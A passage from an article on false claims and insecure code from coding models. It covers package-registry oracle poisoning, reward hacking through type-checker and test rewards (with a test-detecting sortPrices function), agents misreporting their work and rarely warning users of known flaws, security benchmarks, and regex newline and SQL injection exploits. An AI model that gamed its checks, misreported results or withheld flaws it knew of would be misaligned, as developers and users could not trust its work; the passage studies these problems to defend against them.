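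The test was fairly easy, though, because its 40 prompts were variants of the 20 training tasks, written by ChatGPT. The results therefore show that the training carries over to new wording, but not whether it carries over to new tasks. The starting rates are also unusually high because the researchers chose tasks that provoke invented names.

One of the paper's examples shows a limit of the oracle. When asked for a Python web framework before training, the model suggested installing `wsgi` and `asgi`, which the researchers classed as invented. After training, it suggested `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`, which both passed the lookup, even though `wsgiref` comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

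### Oracle poisoning

An attacker can exploit this training method by registering a package under an invented name. The lookup then succeeds, the label changes from "invented" to "valid", and the training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. They point out that the process would not detect it, because a malicious registration looks the same as a legitimate one.

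At the 1% registration rate that Churilov found, poisoning would change few labels and so would hardly affect the measured success of the training. But an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, and a single name could do a lot of damage if the training made the model recommend it regularly.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend training on a copy of the registry that has been audited for such packages. A developer could also use a copy from before the model's release, when nobody outside the company could have collected the names it invents. That copy could still contain packages registered under names that older models invented, and a checker using it would wrongly label newer packages as invented. Holding back recent registrations until someone has reviewed them would reduce both problems but take some manual work.

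### When a model learns to satisfy the checker

Even if nobody tampers with the oracle, training teaches a model to satisfy the checker, which may not be what the developer wanted. Biagiola and colleagues saw this when they trained two models to write code that their TypeScript tool would accept. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem. A solution earned 1 point if it passed the type checker and 0 if it didn't, whether or not it solved the problem.

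On HumanEval, the share of solutions that passed the type checker rose from 72% to 92%. Programs from the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, also compiled about 8% more often, but when it wrote without constraints, the share that passed the tests fell by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute this fall to the reward, which favoured code with correct types even when it gave wrong results. The training problems came from the same benchmark, which should have made a fall less likely. The larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, kept a pass rate of about 82%, so this kind of reward doesn't always lower the pass rate.

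Tests are a better reward than types because they check results, but a model can satisfy them without solving the problem. Suppose the only test of a sorting function uses the prices 10, 9 and 1. This function passes:

```
function sortPrices(prices) {
  if (prices.join() === "10,9,1") return [1, 9, 10];
  return prices.sort();
}
```

The function detects the test and returns the expected answer, but given 20 and 3, it leaves them in the wrong order. Training based only on the test result would reward this function as much as a correct one, and could teach the model to write more functions like it.

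Tests can also mislead when the agent isn't trying to game them. Lin and colleagues found that when commercial agents failed to fix a bug, 81% to 100% of the patches had still passed the agent's own checks, depending on the agent and the set of bugs. The agents may have chosen tests that missed the problem. But if a developer had used those checks as the reward, most of these failures would have counted as successes.

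Yang, He and colleagues found that agents often misreport their work, so a reward based on the agent's own account would be weaker still. A model rewarded for convincingly stating that the tests passed can earn that reward without running them.

Developers have several ways to make a checker harder to exploit:

- **Hidden tests.** The agent works without seeing the tests that determine its score, as with the official tests in Lin and colleagues' experiment. If developers use the same hidden tests for long enough, training can still fit the model to them, so it helps to generate new inputs. A few random prices would expose `sortPrices`.
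- **Different kinds of checker.** A program that has to satisfy both the type checker and the tests can't earn a reward just by having correct types.
- **Logs of what ran.** The software around the model can run the checks and record the results itself. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did this with the Rust compiler, so the model never had to say whether its code compiled. The log should include the output as well as the exit code, because a script can signal success after a failed test, as happened with the translation system SACTOR.

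These measures make it harder to earn a reward for wrong code. They don't help with mistakes that none of the checkers can detect, such as an explanation that misdescribes a working program.

### Do the gains extend to explanations?

The experiments with constrained decoding, compiler feedback and type rewards measured whether code compiled or passed tests, so they don't show whether models also made fewer false claims about the language. A model that has learned to write `prices.sort((a, b) => a - b)` might have become less likely to say that plain `sort()` orders numbers by size, or it might have learned the pattern without changing what it says about `sort()`.

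The package training comes closest to a test, because its invented-name rate is based on the model's answers to questions about packages. After training, fewer of the names in those answers were invented, so the training did improve some direct answers. But the model had trained on answers of the same kind, and a list of packages is much simpler than an explanation of what a function does.

The training also changed how the model responded to ordinary instructions. Spracklen and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every token the same probability and grows as they differ. For the 7B model, the divergence was 0.08 on code, 0.99 on ordinary instructions and 1.42 on questions about packages. The effect on ordinary instructions was therefore about 70% as large as on the package questions, which the training was meant to change. KL divergence doesn't show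 whether the new responses were more or less accurate.

A direct test would be to ask the model the same questions about language behaviour before and after training, and check each answer by running code. A developer could also train the model on such questions and reward each explanation that passes its test. The reward would then depend on how well the software turns English claims into programs, and a model could earn it by making claims too weak to fail, such as "`sort()` returns an array". The developer would also have to reward useful detail, but running the code can't measure how useful an explanation is.

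## Wrong security advice and the people who trust it

A false explanation of real code can give attackers a way into a program, as invented package names do through slopsquatting. Suppose a website allows only lowercase letters in usernames, and a programmer asks a coding assistant how to check this in Python. The assistant recommends `re.match(r'^[a-z]+$', name)` and says that `^` marks the start of the text, `[a-z]+` matches one or more lowercase letters and `$` marks the end, so no other character can get through.

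The explanation is wrong about `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a newline (the character that ends a line) if the newline is the last character. The check therefore accepts "abc" followed by a newline. In JavaScript, the same pattern rejects that text unless the programmer turns on multi-line matching, so the explanation would be true there. Two lines of Python settle the question:

```
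print(bool(re.match(r'^[a-z]+$', 'abc\n')))     # True
print(bool(re.fullmatch(r'[a-z]+', 'abc\n')))   # False
```

The first line shows that the assistant's claim is false, and the second shows a check that works. `fullmatch` succeeds only if the pattern matches the whole text, and `[a-z]+` can't match a newline.

A seemingly harmless newline at the end of a username could let an attacker act as the website's administrator. Suppose an account called `admin` already exists, and the attacker asks for the username `admin\n`, where `\n` is the newline.

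| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the characters | Runs `re.match` on `admin\n` | Accepts the name |
| Check for duplicates | Compares `admin\n` with `admin` | Finds no duplicate |
| Look up permissions later | Removes spaces and newlines from the ends, leaving `admin` | Gives the attacker the administrator's permissions |

The last two steps would be safe if the first did what the assistant claimed. Ordinary testing would probably miss the mistake, because "abc", "Abc", "abc1", an empty name and even "abc" followed by two newlines all give the expected result.

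### What it takes to show that code is safe

One run refuted the claim about `re.match`, and a short argument from the definition of `fullmatch` proves the corrected claim for every text. The claim "This function is safe against injection" is harder to prove because it also depends on an attacker model, a description of what the attacker can see and control.

In the earlier query, `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`, an attacker can enter `' OR '1'='1` as the name. The condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is always true, so the database returns every user. The usual repair is to write `WHERE name = ?` and send the name separately, so that the database treats it as data whatever it contains. But if the function also lets visitors choose which column to sort by, and joins that choice into the command, an attacker can inject SQL there instead. The repaired function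 is safe only under an attacker model in which the attacker controls nothing but the name.

A proof can cover all inputs, but only for the stated property and attacker model. An exploit test attacks the running program and gives very strong evidence of a flaw when it succeeds, but when it fails, it rules out only that attack. A coding standard bans risky constructs, such as database commands built by joining text. It can catch a flaw before anyone has worked out an attack, but it also bans some harmless code, and code that follows the rules can still be vulnerable.

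*SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), calls such programs "compliant but vulnerable". The username check, for example, follows the common rule that a program should validate its input, but validates it incorrectly.

### Attacking the programs that models write

Several benchmarks now measure security by running real attacks. *BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write 28 small web back ends (the parts of websites that run on the server) in each of 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks. Software tests whether each program works and then attacks it. For example, it can put a file containing a random code outside the folder the program is meant to use, then try to fetch the file through the program. If the code comes back, the program is vulnerable. In early 2025, the best of 11 models wrote programs that were both correct and secure in 35% of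 the tasks.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote working programs in 81% of the tasks and programs that were both working and secure in 60%, so about a quarter of its working programs were vulnerable. The researchers left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources, because these often relied on limits that the task did not specify.

Even the 60% is an upper bound, since a program passes if the prepared attacks fail. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new attacks for the same 28 back ends, and these flagged more than twice as many programs as the original expert-written ones. The researchers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one unsound, so false alarms don't explain the difference. The new attacks also missed 164 insecure programs that the originals had caught, mostly because they didn't look for passwords stored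 as plain text.

Other benchmarks start from existing software. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 feature requests from real projects. The security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on tasks from this collection, and its *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports the best result so far on the company's leaderboard.

| Tasks | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
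|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% |
| 40 new back ends by von Arx and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% |
| Feature requests, Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-Agent | 57% | 11.8% |
| Feature requests, Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% |

The last two rows suggest a large improvement, although the agent software and the exact set of tasks differ. The tasks are unusually hard to do securely because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had first implemented with a vulnerability. The 37.4% therefore doesn't mean that most of an agent's everyday code is insecure. Endor Labs sets aside certain tasks to detect models that recall the original project's fix instead of working one out.

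### Reminders and requirements

A programmer can ask for secure code, but this may help less than it appears to. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) supplied a model with security requirements from a knowledge base and tested the resulting programs on BaxBench's 28 back ends. Added up over its three runs, the results are:

| Instructions | Working programs, out of 84 | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
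|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 73 | 51 | 70% |
| General security requirements | 58 | 49 | 84% |
| Reminder written to match the attacks | 67 | 58 | 87% |

With the requirements, a larger share of the working programs was secure, but fewer programs worked, so the number that were both working and secure stayed about the same. The reminder that matched the attacks did better, but to use it a programmer would have to know which attacks to expect.

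### Copying the flaws next door

The most recent tests show that the security of the code an agent writes also depends on the code it finds in the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. They prepared two versions of each of 20 tasks, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar function in a neighbouring file, copied its bounds check if there was one and left the check out if there wasn't.

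Code counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer crashed the program. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 91% when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The other four agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also did worse when the similar code was insecure, and the average drop was 35 percentage points. A general reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores to 100% and 68%, which narrowed the gap from 49 to 32 points.

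The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web back ends alongside unrelated ones. Insecure unrelated back ends lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The C and C++ tasks forced agents to rely on the surrounding code, which probably explains most of the difference.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, they identified the actual flaw in about 70% of cases. But agents rarely warned users unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A programmer who relied only on the final message would usually not learn about the flaw.

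### Code that was supposed to meet a standard

A similar gap appears when models receive explicit rules. MISRA C++, a coding standard for safety-critical software such as that in cars and aircraft, bans ambiguous, unsafe or undefined constructs. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write C++ code that computes checksums (short numbers used to detect corrupted data) and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. Umer then checked the code with the static analyser PC-lint Plus.

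| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs met the standard, and the one with the fewest violations didn't compile. If a chatbot had told its user that the code was fully compliant, running the analyser would have shown at once that this was false.

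But the counts are a poor measure of danger. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, where each number triggered one or two warnings about converting between types. Many of the violations in the other chatbots' code concerned unused variables or values that the code should have marked as constant. Umer also gave each chatbot only one prompt, which didn't specify an edition of the standard. The analyser used the 2008 rules, although a new edition had come out in 2023.

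When Umer pointed out a specific violation to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, each corrected it. Patir and colleagues found the same difference between knowledge and practice on a larger scale. They turned 456 published secure coding rules into 6,382 questions, and current models scored far above chance. Models that understood the rules better also tended to write more secure code, but they all applied the rules less reliably than they answered questions about them.

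### What people do with the answers

The harm a false claim does depends partly on whether the programmer believes it. In the best-known study of this, which is now dated, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave security-related programming tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those who had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate how secure it was.

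*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. The 12 participants in a user study overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones 35% of the time, partly because ChatGPT's were thorough and well written.

Newer studies have not found that assistants make code less secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each did two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. On that task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The developers with Copilot finished in 23 minutes on average, compared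 with 62 for those without it.

No program in either group was fully secure. In the other task, for example, nobody checked that the certificate a server presented belonged to that server, so an attacker with a certificate for a different site could impersonate the server. Because everyone failed, the study could not have detected an effect on the share of fully secure programs. It could only compare individual mistakes, which were about equally common with and without Copilot.

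Most participants were nevertheless confident. After each task, they rated how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 3 of 44 cases when they used Copilot and 8 of 44 when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overconfidence was common even without an assistant, so Copilot can't be the only cause.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 159 developers built part of a website in Python, using either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers gave each working program one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The scores averaged 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences weren't significant after statistical adjustment.

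The effect of using AI varied by type of vulnerability, which the averages don't show. About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with Gemini. But around 95% of the programs in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, although the paper gives two estimates of how much more secure it was.

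Mousavi and colleagues also summarise two other early experiments, by Sandoval and colleagues and by Asare and colleagues, with results unlike Perry's.

| Study | People | Assistant | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | At most 10% more critical bugs |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Significantly worse |
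| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Better on the harder problem only |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini | Slightly better, not significant |

Perry's result doesn't support a claim about assistants in general. Better models may explain why later studies didn't reproduce it, but Sandoval's participants also used Codex, so the choice of tasks and people probably mattered too. None of the five studies tested today's leading models or agents that write most of a program unaided.

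Coding agents also change when people think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and coding sessions with 15 engineers, found that the engineers now consider security mainly when reviewing code, rather than while writing it. This makes false assurances more dangerous, because a reviewer who believes that a username check admits only letters has little reason to test it with a newline.

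### Human advice and human code

People also give wrong advice, so an assistant's errors matter most when it replaces a better source. Jost and colleagues cite an experiment by Acar and colleagues in which 54 Android developers used different sources of information. Those who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. A programmer may therefore lose little by switching to an assistant from a forum, but more by switching from documentation. However, other readers can correct a forum answer in public, whereas usually only one person sees an assistant's answer.

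Another study by Asare and colleagues tested Copilot in places selected because human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities there, and Copilot reproduced only about a third of them. The human failure rate in this comparison was therefore 100% by design, and the study didn't measure how often Copilot makes mistakes where people don't.

A stronger defence of assistants is that they can find many flaws, including their own. The leading model scored 80% in November 2026 on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs. Mousavi and colleagues extended 38 of their participants' Copilot conversations by asking Copilot to review and improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 insecure choices of encryption protocol and 42% of the missing certificate checks, but did not fix the main problems in the Gmail task.

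It therefore makes sense to have an assistant review its code as a separate step. But these results measure mostly recall. Sun and colleagues asked for a review only when they already knew the code was vulnerable, so their 70% doesn't show how often the agents would report flaws in secure code. Many such false alarms might lead programmers to ignore the warnings. For injection and similar flaws, the assistant can support a warning with a working attack that the programmer can run.

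### Showing people the result of a check

A programmer who sees `True` next to `'abc\n'` will find it hard to go on believing that the check admits only letters. But neither Mousavi and colleagues nor Jost and colleagues tested whether such evidence changes what people accept. One of Mousavi's participants asked Copilot to double-check its code, and Copilot replaced a setting that trusted every certificate. Another asked for a security review, received relevant advice about storing login credentials and finished the task without acting on it. These two cases suggest that warning programmers about a problem may be less effective than repairing the code.

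In a direct experiment, researchers could show programmers a mixture of true and false claims about security. One group would see only the assistant's explanation, and another would also see a short program and its output. The researchers would count how many false claims each group accepted and how many true ones it rejected. Some of the programs should appear to confirm a false claim, for example by testing the username pattern only on "abc", because a passing check could make people trust a wrong answer more.
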